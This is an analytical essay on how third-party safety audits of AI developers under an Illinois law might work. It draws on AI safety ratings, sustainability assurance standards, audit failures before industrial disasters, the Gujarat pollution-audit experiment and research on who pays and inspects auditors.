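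Anyone who wants to run such a test on AI companies should keep dated copies of the ratings. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, compared two versions of Refinitiv's historical ESG scores and found that Refinitiv had changed many of them after the fact. Companies with higher scores had better stock market performance in the rewritten data, but not in the original data. A researcher who downloaded only the later version would have concluded that the ratings had predicted performance, though the scores available to investors at the time had not. Refinitiv may have had an innocent reason for the changes, such as a new method, but the rewritten scores still can't show whether the original ones predicted performance.

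### Three ratings of AI companies

Several groups already rate AI developers, without any legal mandate. Three of them publish enough detail for a comparison.

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, from public documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The experts gave each company a letter grade in up to six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance, and could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain results to get an overall grade. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

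SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, rates only what companies have promised in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest possible standard, and "we may consider" earns less than "we will". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the companies' best provisions on every criterion would score only 51%.

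*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) rates 13 companies on transparency by checking whether they disclosed enough to satisfy 100 indicators, ranging from training data and energy use to bug bounties and whistleblower policies. Seven of the companies prepared their own transparency reports, and the researchers gathered information on the other six with some help from AI agents. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

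Only the third of these groups set out to measure transparency, but all three reward it to some extent. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. That resembles the questionnaire problem in ESG ratings. The Future of Life Institute counts answering its survey as one of its 37 indicators. In 2026, xAI didn't answer, for the first time since the first edition, and fell from fourth place to seventh. But its grades suggest much larger problems than an unanswered survey.

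### How far the AI ratings agree

Five companies appear in all three ratings. The places in brackets are among these five only.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, 2026 (out of 4.3) | Stelling and colleagues (SaferAI) | Wan and colleagues, 2025 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (1st) | 34% (1st) | 46 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) | 35 (3rd) |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the last column) | 2.01 (3rd) | 20% (4th) | 41 (2nd) |
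| Meta | 1.32 (4th) | 21% (3rd) | 31 (4th) |
| xAI | 0.65 (5th) | 16% (5th) | 14 (5th) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. If *d* is the difference between a company's two places and *n* is the number of companies, then:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The AI Safety Index and SaferAI differ only on Google DeepMind and Meta, each by one place. The sum of the squared differences is therefore 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and

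ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90

The AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index differ only by a swap of OpenAI and Google, so their correlation is also 0.90. SaferAI and the Transparency Index differ by one place on OpenAI, two on Google and one on Meta. The squared differences sum to 6, which gives a correlation of 0.70.

Five companies are far too few to show that these assessors agree more than the ESG raters do, even though those figures are much higher than the ESG raters' 0.54. The ESG figure also compares scores rather than rankings. Two random rankings of five companies would have a correlation of at least 0.90 about 4% of the time and at least 0.70 about 12% of the time. The results also change a lot depending on which companies are included.

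| Pair of ratings | The five companies | Without Anthropic and xAI | Every company the pair shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index and SaferAI | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 (5 companies) |
| AI Safety Index and Transparency Index | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.79 (8 companies) |
| SaferAI and Transparency Index | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.54 (6 companies) |

All three groups put Anthropic first and xAI last among the five companies, which accounts for most of their agreement. Each group orders the three companies in between differently. Adding Amazon to the comparison between SaferAI and the Transparency Index lowers the correlation from 0.70 to 0.54. SaferAI rates Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind. If SaferAI had given double weight to its "risk treatment" group of criteria, Google DeepMind would have ranked above Meta, and its correlation with the AI Safety Index would have been 1.

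The ratings also cover different periods. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's framework of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026, while the Future of Life Institute's experts saw evidence up to June 2026. In the institute's previous edition, from winter 2025, xAI ranked above Meta. That edition is closer in time to the other two ratings, yet it correlates with them less than the latest edition does (0.70 with SaferAI and 0.80 with the Transparency Index). A company can move several places in half a year because its conduct changed or because the raters' view of it did, and the ranks alone aren't enough to tell which.

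The ratings are not independent either. For its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on the evidence SaferAI had collected, though its own experts did the grading. This overlap produces some agreement between the two organizations' ratings.

The halo effect could be at work here too. In the AI Safety Index's published letter grades, ties aside, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI rank in that order in all six domains. This could mean that the better companies are better at everything, or that the experts graded each company according to a settled opinion of it. The order varies more in SaferAI's scores, where xAI ties with Google DeepMind on both identifying and analysing risks, beats it on governance (16% to 11%), and falls far behind on treating risks (5% to 27%).

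The institute has several experts grade the same company on the same evidence, which is almost exactly the experiment this question needs. However, it keeps the individual grades confidential and publishes only the averages. SaferAI's process doesn't help either, because its researchers reviewed one another's scores until few disagreements remained.

### Same order, different verdict

A rank correlation doesn't depend on where the pass mark is, but an Illinois audit is closer to a pass or fail than to a ranking. On safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute's experts gave Anthropic a B−, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%, a clear fail in most schools, though both ranked it first. The framework had changed between the assessments, but the difference in standards probably matters more. SaferAI deliberately chose a demanding standard from older industries, and no company came close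 to meeting it.

Scores can differ even more when assessors consider different evidence. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%, and they report that AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave the same companies 20% and 5%. They explain that AI Lab Watch also considered things like published safety research, while they looked only at what the frameworks promised. Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments about modelling threats and monitoring models after release. Both ratings could be right about what they measure, so a reader who wants to know whether Meta is safe has to decide which of those things matters more.

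Two Illinois auditors assessing the same company would work from the same law and the same framework, which removes some of the scope problem. To reach the same verdict, they would still need to interpret the undefined phrase "substantially complied" the same way.

### Agreeing and being right

High agreement between assessors would not prove that their ratings of AI companies are accurate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the main credit-rating agencies wrongly agreed that many mortgage securities were very safe.

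Raters who read the same public documents can easily make the same mistake. If a company describes an excellent testing programme but doesn't carry it out, every rater who reads the description will give the company credit for it, and the ratings will agree. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also can't assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

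To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 30% of the variation in each rater's scores reflects how well companies manage risk, 50% reflects how well they write about it, and 20% is the rater's own independent error. Any two raters' scores would then have a correlation of 0.80, but each rater's scores would have a correlation with actual risk management of only √0.30, or about 0.55. Averaging the scores of many raters would raise this to at most √(0.30 / 0.80), or about 0.61, because averaging removes the raters' independent errors but not their shared error of rewarding companies for writing well.

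In one small example of the gap between documents and conduct, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually publish them. Stelling and colleagues report this, but they score the promise, not whether the company kept it. They note that without independent auditing, outsiders can't tell a company with strong practices and thin documents from one with strong documents and poor follow-through.

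The best argument for the access view is that an auditor who reads a company's internal test records can catch it if it didn't do the testing. Outside raters can't do that from its website, however many of them there are. But auditors with access will judge outcomes as well as policies, and Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi found that assessors disagree most about outcomes. Two auditors inside the same company might well agree less than two raters outside it, even if both auditors are closer to the truth.

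Checking that would require an independent measure of how safe the companies are. Later news provides a rough one for ESG ratings. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on the AI ratings, and it would be hard with nine or thirteen companies and only a few years of scores. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the link between a better framework and lower risk is an assumption.

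## What an auditor's sign-off establishes

Unlike an outside rater, an auditor with access doesn't have to take a company's documents on trust. How much this helps a reader depends on what the auditor did before signing. Accountants recognise two levels of sign-off, limited assurance and reasonable assurance, which differ more than their names suggest.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors give reasonable assurance on a company's annual accounts. This means they have high confidence, though not certainty, and conclude that the information is correct in all material respects, judged by stated criteria. ("Material" means large enough to influence a reader's decision.) In limited assurance, the auditor states only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the information is materially wrong.

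An auditor can use either level under ISSA 5000, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for checking sustainability reports, which takes effect on December 15, 2026. A staff guide, IAASB (2025), compares the two levels step by step. Suppose a mining company reports its injury rate.

1. The auditor learns how the company produces the figure and where it could go wrong. For limited assurance, the auditor can judge the risk for the figure as a whole. For reasonable assurance, the auditor considers each kind of error separately, such as missing injuries or miscounted working hours.
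2. The auditor makes checks aimed at those risks. For limited assurance, this typically means questioning managers and seeing whether the figure looks plausible next to last year's. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would usually also test the company's controls and trace a sample of entries back to the original records.
3. If nothing looks wrong, the limited assurance auditor can stop. If something does, the auditor has to keep digging until a material error seems unlikely or is certain. For reasonable assurance, the auditor needs enough evidence for a positive opinion even when nothing looks wrong.
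4. The auditor writes the conclusion in one of the two forms.

Limited assurance has no minimum amount of checking at the second step, but the auditor must have enough evidence to support the conclusion. The resulting assurance can range from an increase in readers' confidence that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance. Two reports with identical conclusions can therefore reflect very different amounts of work. The model wording in IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) at least includes a warning that limited assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance.

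The amount of checking matters a lot when errors are rare. If 2% of a company's records are false, the chance that a random sample of *n* records includes at least one false one is about:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If 2% of the entries in an injury log are false, a random sample of 10 has an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. But even a large sample can miss injuries that managers left out of the log, since every entry in it may be genuine. To catch those omissions, the auditor has to start with another source, perhaps the site clinic's records, and look for those patients in the log.

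An auditor needs some knowledge of the business to know where else to look for evidence. In one of the IAASB guide's examples, a maker of tinned food attributes a fall in its emissions to a lockdown that cut production. A member of the audit team thinks people probably bought more tinned food during lockdown and suggests checking the sales records, which show that sales rose. An AI auditor would need similar knowledge to judge, for example, why a model's score on a dangerous-capability test had suddenly dropped.

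Neither level of assurance establishes whether the company performed well. A mining company with a terrible injury rate can get a clean opinion if it reports the rate accurately.

### How much companies get checked

Most large companies now pay for some assurance, and most of it is limited assurance. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and two other accounting bodies surveyed about 1,400 large companies in 22 jurisdictions, and IFAC summarises the results in *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026). Morrison's *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve* (2026) gives more of the survey's figures, including those for the United States.

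| Reporting year 2024 | All 22 jurisdictions | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that reported some sustainability information | 97% | 95% |
| Companies that had at least some of it assured | 75% | 88% |
| Share of assurance that was limited | 83% | 99% |
| Share of assurance done by audit firms | 59% | 32% |

The 75% is up from 51% in 2019, but it overstates how much information gets checked. In an earlier edition of the survey, IFAC (2023) counted a company as having assurance even if the auditor checked only a single greenhouse gas figure. The share of limited assurance was already 80% to 83% each year from 2019 to 2021. Many more companies now buy assurance, but they haven't moved to the stronger kind.

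The European Union had planned to move companies from limited to reasonable assurance. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 required limited assurance at first, and the European Commission was to adopt standards for reasonable assurance by October 2028 if a study found the change feasible. IFAC (2023) called a requirement for reasonable assurance "a necessary final step", though IFAC's members would have earned fees from the extra work.

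EU lawmakers cancelled that step in February 2026, in a package of cuts to reporting rules known as the first omnibus. The stated reason in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) was to avoid higher assurance costs. The directive also limited mandatory reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, and gave the Commission until July 2027 to adopt the limited assurance standards, nine months later than planned. The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026) reported on November 12 that the Commission was consulting on a draft until January 18, 2027.

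Companies had complained about the assurance providers' work and asked for more flexibility. The lawmakers also worried that assurers were inadvertently encouraging companies to report more than they needed to. That concern is reasonable, but the episode is a reason for caution about any plan to start AI audits gently and tighten them later. According to IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), most jurisdictions with mandatory sustainability assurance, or moving toward it, planned the same progression from limited to reasonable assurance.

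Assurance may make reported figures more accurate. In *Corporate Social Responsibility Assurance and Reporting Quality*, Brian Ballou and colleagues (2018) found that companies with assurance more often issued restatements, which correct something published earlier. This is probably because assurers were finding old mistakes, which an unchecked company can leave uncorrected for years.

*On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting* (Florian Berg, Jaime Oliver Huidobro and Roberto Rigobon, 2024) found that companies with assured emissions data reported higher emissions for their size than companies without it. A useful check would produce this result if companies tend to undercount their emissions. But companies often choose whether to buy assurance, and the ones that do may differ in other ways, so the result is not conclusive. The evidence mildly favours the view that even light checks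 correct some numbers, but it gives little indication of whether anyone was safer as a result.

### Three sign-offs before disasters

A check can fail because it doesn't cover the danger, or because the people doing it work badly or give in to pressure. These failures need different remedies, and three well-known disasters show why. (Three disasters can't show how often sign-offs fail, since nobody writes about the certified factory that didn't burn down.)

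A fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people on September 11, 2012. Workers died behind barred windows and locked exits. About three weeks before the fire, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions, after a local contractor inspected it on RINA's behalf.

SA8000 covers health and safety, including fire, so the check wasn't too narrow. Either the inspectors missed obvious hazards, the factory hid them, or somebody chose not to report them, and we can't tell which from the certificate. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but that doesn't excuse certifying the factory, because a fire inspection is supposed to establish that people can get out however a fire starts.

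The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed on April 24, 2013, killing 1,134 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had visited factories inside it on behalf of Western buyers to check labour conditions, but their assignment did not include the strength of the building. When victims sued the Canadian retailer Loblaw and its auditor, Bureau Veritas, in Ontario, the limited scope of the audits was one reason the case failed.

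An honest and careful auditor could have passed those factories. The owner had added upper floors without proper permission, which checking payslips and working hours would not reveal. The day before the collapse, an engineer looked at cracks in the building and declared it unsafe, so a single inspection of the structure was enough to find the danger. A bank on a lower floor sent its staff home, but the factory managers still called their workers in the next morning.

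A dam holding back mining waste for the company Vale collapsed at Brumadinho, Brazil, on January 25, 2019, killing 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had been assigned to check exactly the right thing, the dam's stability, and had declared the dam stable in June and September 2018.

Engineers express a dam's stability as a factor of safety, which is its strength divided by the load on it. At 1.0, the dam is about to fail. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a factor of 1.09 for the kind of sudden strength loss that later destroyed this dam. Experts advising Vale had recommended a minimum of 1.3. In internal emails obtained by investigators, one of the engineers doubted that the firm could properly sign and expected pressure from Vale. The firm signed anyway, using a lower minimum of 1.05.

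In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of obtaining fraudulent stability declarations. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle without admitting or denying the allegations. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the dam's collapse. By the commission's account, the engineers had measured the danger, but the public declaration stated only that the dam was stable.

More thorough checking might well have exposed the locked exits in Karachi. It would not have helped at Rana Plaza, because the auditors were checking things like payslips, not the building's structure. At Brumadinho the dam's safety factor had already been calculated, so the remedy would have been an engineer who could refuse to sign, or a rule that the safety factor and the recommended minimum must appear next to the verdict.

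### Four levels for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much a reader can rely on an audit of an AI company. The accountants' two levels measure how sure an auditor is about a given statement. The AALs also reflect how much of the company the auditor examines and how much the auditor has to trust what staff say.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss |
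|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; testing one system through its programming interface, some internal documents, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and paperwork | Abilities that take skill to bring out; paperwork that doesn't match practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, testing with safeguards removed, logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Sloppiness; cherry-picked test results; broken promises in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
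| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, constant monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

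The example conclusions become much more useful at higher levels. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, an auditor might report having reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. The auditor continues to assume that the company isn't running an elaborate deception until AAL-4.

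When Brundage and colleagues published the scheme in January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and pointed to early pilots. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways of protecting trade secrets. They described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time, but gave possible dates of early and late 2027 if serious investment began soon. The first Illinois audits come after all these dates, so the law's timing doesn't rule out any level, though counting on the top two would be optimistic.

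Cost may matter sooner than feasibility. The same authors estimate, very loosely, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A proper AAL-2 audit could therefore cost a developer at least as much as the maximum Illinois fine for a first violation. Those sums are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but an auditor competing on price will be tempted to offer a less thorough audit.

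### Which level Illinois requires

The Illinois Act, SB 315, doesn't name a level in either scheme, but its wording points toward reasonable assurance. The Illinois General Assembly called the exercise an "audit" and tied it to "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase American accountants use for their rules on auditing financial statements, where the auditor gives reasonable assurance. The report must also describe whether the developer "has substantially complied", and an auditor who wrote only that nothing had come to light would arguably not meet that requirement.

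The American accounting profession's attestation standards have long barred accountants from giving limited assurance on internal controls or on compliance with laws, the two things the Illinois auditor must assess. But those standards don't bind an AI safety organisation that takes the job. It could do a lighter check and argue that best practice in its own field allows it. An attentive reader might notice the lighter check from the report's description of methods.

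Under the Illinois Act, an auditor might see the decision records and test logs that AAL-2 calls for, but the Act doesn't expressly grant the model testing and staff interviews that even AAL-1 includes. The auditor could confirm from the records that a company held its release meeting and that the right person approved the launch, but without access to the model, couldn't confirm that the test results given to that person were right.

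### Passing a strict audit with a weak framework

A developer with a poor safety framework and perfectly clear promises could pass an audit even if Illinois auditors gave reasonable assurance and got all the access they wanted.

Suppose a company's framework commits it to asking every new model fifty multiple-choice questions about biology, and to holding back any model that scores above 95%. Its latest model scores 91%. The auditor reruns the test and gets the same score, confirms that the tested model is the one on sale, and interviews the staff who approved the launch. The auditor has done the job properly, and the company gets a clean report. But the questions are about textbook facts, and the real danger is that the model can help a trained biologist through the difficult laboratory steps, which nobody tested.

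This is the Rana Plaza problem, and a higher level of assurance about compliance doesn't solve it. Say there is a 60% chance that a company's framework is good enough to prevent a disaster if followed, and an 80% chance that the company follows it. If the two are independent, the chance that the framework protects the public is 0.60 × 0.80, or 48%. A light audit that finds compliance might raise the second figure to 88%, which brings the total to about 53%. A strict one might raise it to 98%, for a total of about 59%. Even an infallible compliance audit can't get the total above 60%, because it tells us nothing about the first figure. (All of these numbers are invented.)

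Supporters of the law can reply that the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail. An auditor who took this duty seriously would ask who chose the fifty questions, whether anyone objected, and what happened to the objection. If the head of safety had asked for laboratory-based tests and the product team had refused, that would belong in the report, and readers would learn far more from it than from the word "complied".

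The Act's list of what a framework must describe also helps. A developer has to explain how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before deploying a model, and how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If the developer promises a real review in its framework, the auditor can ask to see it. If the developer promises to follow an outside standard that calls for better biology tests, relying on the fifty questions is a deviation from the framework.

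This reply is right about what an ambitious auditor could do. But the same company could have excellent controls over a bad test, with a powerful executive ensuring that every model answers all fifty questions. The Act covers the power of senior personnel responsible for "implementation", so a cautious auditor could examine how reliably the company gives the test without assessing whether the test is any good.

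## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

An auditor who reads the Illinois Act narrowly will probably write a more favorable report than one who reads it broadly, and the developer chooses which auditor to hire. The best evidence on how much this choice matters comes from an experiment on factory pollution in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant in the experiment hired and paid a private firm to do its audit. The firm's staff had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the waste water and chimney gases, and report the results to the plant and the state regulator.

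On paper, these rules were in some ways stricter than the Illinois audit clause. Every team member needed a relevant degree, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

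Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
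4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of those plants, without warning their auditors, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

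Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Auditors seem to have been making up numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

The table covers all the pollutants. The last two rows are calculated from the study's estimates, assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty.

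| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of violations that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a passing reading hid a violation | 34% | 8% |

Under the old system, 44% of readings broke the limit, and a pass lowered the chance of a violation only to 34%. A regulator who already knew the overall rate would have learned little from a pass. Under the new system, a pass lowered the chance of a violation from 38% to 8%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors' readings for airborne particles still clustered below the limit more than the back-check readings did.

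About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this pattern. It rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest reports changed a plant's behaviour when it had reason to fear the consequences. An Illinois developer has less to fear from a $1 million fine than a plant has from closure, though the developer's report will be public, and customers or investors may react to it.

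### What the experiment can't separate

The researchers tested the four parts as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether random assignment alone would have worked, or how much of the improvement came from the back-checks.

Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more honestly at the plants they were assigned than at the plants that hired them. So the improvement didn't come from better firms joining the new system. It also didn't come simply from auditors having more money, because they could have spent that money on either kind of audit.

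There is weaker evidence that two of the parts, pay for accuracy and back-checks, had effects of their own. Just when pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, though something else could have changed at the same time. When the colleges started visiting plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had one of those plants back-checked began to report more accurately, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

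Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part of the package depends on the others. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no back-checks could keep the fee and invent the readings. With back-checks but no assignment, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because plants would look for lenient auditors. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory work would have to skimp on it. A government that copied only the cheapest part might gain very little.

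The whole package cost roughly $1,300 more per plant than the old system. The researchers estimate the benefits of cleaner air and water at about $7,300, but they call that figure far from definitive. They also warn that the effect could fade over time if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

### Does it matter who pays?

Other studies come closer to isolating the effect of who pays the auditor. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all done by one large auditing company. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand buying the goods paid, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5.

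This effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat. In these data the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid had limited power over the auditor. Perhaps letting a company choose its auditor does more harm than letting it pay the auditor. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle that, and Short and colleagues had no back-checks to show the actual number of violations.

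The number of violations recorded also varied with who was on the audit team. Teams recorded 4% fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before. Teams with more training in auditing skills recorded more, about one extra violation for every seven extra courses, while graduate degrees made no detectable difference. All-male teams recorded the fewest violations, and mixed teams recorded about 7% more. Managers at several auditing firms told Short and colleagues that they mostly put teams together according to who was available and spoke the right language.

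Credit ratings offer a cleaner test of whether it matters who pays. In 1974 Standard & Poor's (S&P) stopped charging investors for its bond ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the gap disappeared.

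The comparison doesn't show whether S&P's old or new ratings were more accurate. But S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating, which is hard to explain as a general change of method. An AI developer resembles those issuers because it can offer a large fee and has a lot to gain or lose from its reputation for safety.

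Having someone other than the audited company pay doesn't guarantee neutrality, either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those upgrades because they can then hold riskier, higher-yield bonds without setting aside as much capital. Similarly, a government that paid for AI audits might prefer reassuring reports if it hoped its own companies would win a technological race.

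### Inspecting the auditors

The United States has tried another remedy in financial auditing, where companies still hire their own auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Its inspectors assess whether an audit firm has followed the law and professional standards, whereas the back-checkers in Gujarat took new samples from the chimneys.

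Most of the evidence suggests these inspections improved audits. Some foreign governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors, which created a natural comparison group. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) reports that foreign auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. The two groups had shown no observable difference before inspections began.

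*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (Defond and Lennox, 2017) studied the kind of work closest to an Illinois audit. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm later issued more adverse opinions, including to clients whose accounts were wrong, and its fees rose. The frequency of inspections may also matter. According to *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*, small and midsize firms did better audits if the board inspected them every year rather than every three years.

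*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Leuz, 2015) describes a study in which share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news after a company's auditor came under the inspection regime, presumably because investors trusted the figures more. Leuz and one of his two co-authors held positions at the PCAOB at the time. The study also measures how much investors trusted the figures, not how accurate the figures were.

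One discouraging result comes from the part of accounting that most resembles AI risk, banks' estimates of how much of their lending they will never get back. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Accuracy of Accounting Estimates?* (Stuber and Hogan, 2021) found that these estimates became more conservative and less accurate as inspectors found more faults with how auditors checked them. Auditors were apparently protecting themselves from criticism. An AI auditor who expected an inspection might likewise prefer conclusions that are easy to defend, such as "the company held the meeting", to a useful but uncertain judgement about danger.

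Inspectors also need records of the audit, and an Illinois auditor whose client restricts copying and note-taking could finish with few of them. The Illinois General Assembly required developers to keep the unredacted report for as long as a model is deployed and for five years afterwards, but the audit clause doesn't require anyone to keep the auditor's working papers.

### The market for AI auditors

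The Illinois bans on financial interests and on fees that depend on the audit's result remove two of the cruder conflicts of interest. The table compares the audit clause with the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois audit clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer may pay |
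| What the fee can depend on | Whatever the two agree | Nothing at first, then accuracy | Anything but the result |
| Who repeats the measurements | Nobody, as a rule | Engineering colleges | No provision |

The clause doesn't limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client, and future fees can influence an auditor as much as this year's. Suppose an audit costs $1 million, of which $200,000 is profit, and the auditor hopes to keep the client for five more years, for a total profit of $1 million. If an honest, critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, writing it costs the auditor $300,000 on average, even if the developer pays this year's fee in full.

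To outweigh that, the expected penalty for wrongly passing a company has to be larger:

penalty × chance of getting caught > $300,000

If a back-check has a 20% chance of exposing the false pass, a penalty of just over $1.5 million is enough to deter it. If the chance is 2%, the penalty has to exceed $15 million, which a small auditor probably couldn't pay. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a rule about fees can't replace back-checks.

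The small number of potential clients makes the problem worse. In Gujarat, one team could audit up to 15 plants a year, so it could bear to lose a client. The Future of Life Institute's latest index graded nine AI companies, which gives a rough idea of the size of this market. An auditor with only two such clients could lose half its income if it displeased one of them.

Scarcity could also help the auditors, because a developer with only three or four qualified firms available can't easily replace one. That advantage may shrink as new firms enter. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* put the time available to build the necessary expertise at roughly a year and a half from the bill's passage. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that this hasn't been enough to keep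 American financial reporting reliable.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk assessments, accepts no payment for this work, but it depends on companies for access and free use of their models. A company that disliked one review could decline the next. Developers cooperated in twelve of the fifteen model evaluations METR lists. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. The Illinois Act requires a developer to give a reviewer access, but it doesn't require the developer to accept one that has criticised it before.

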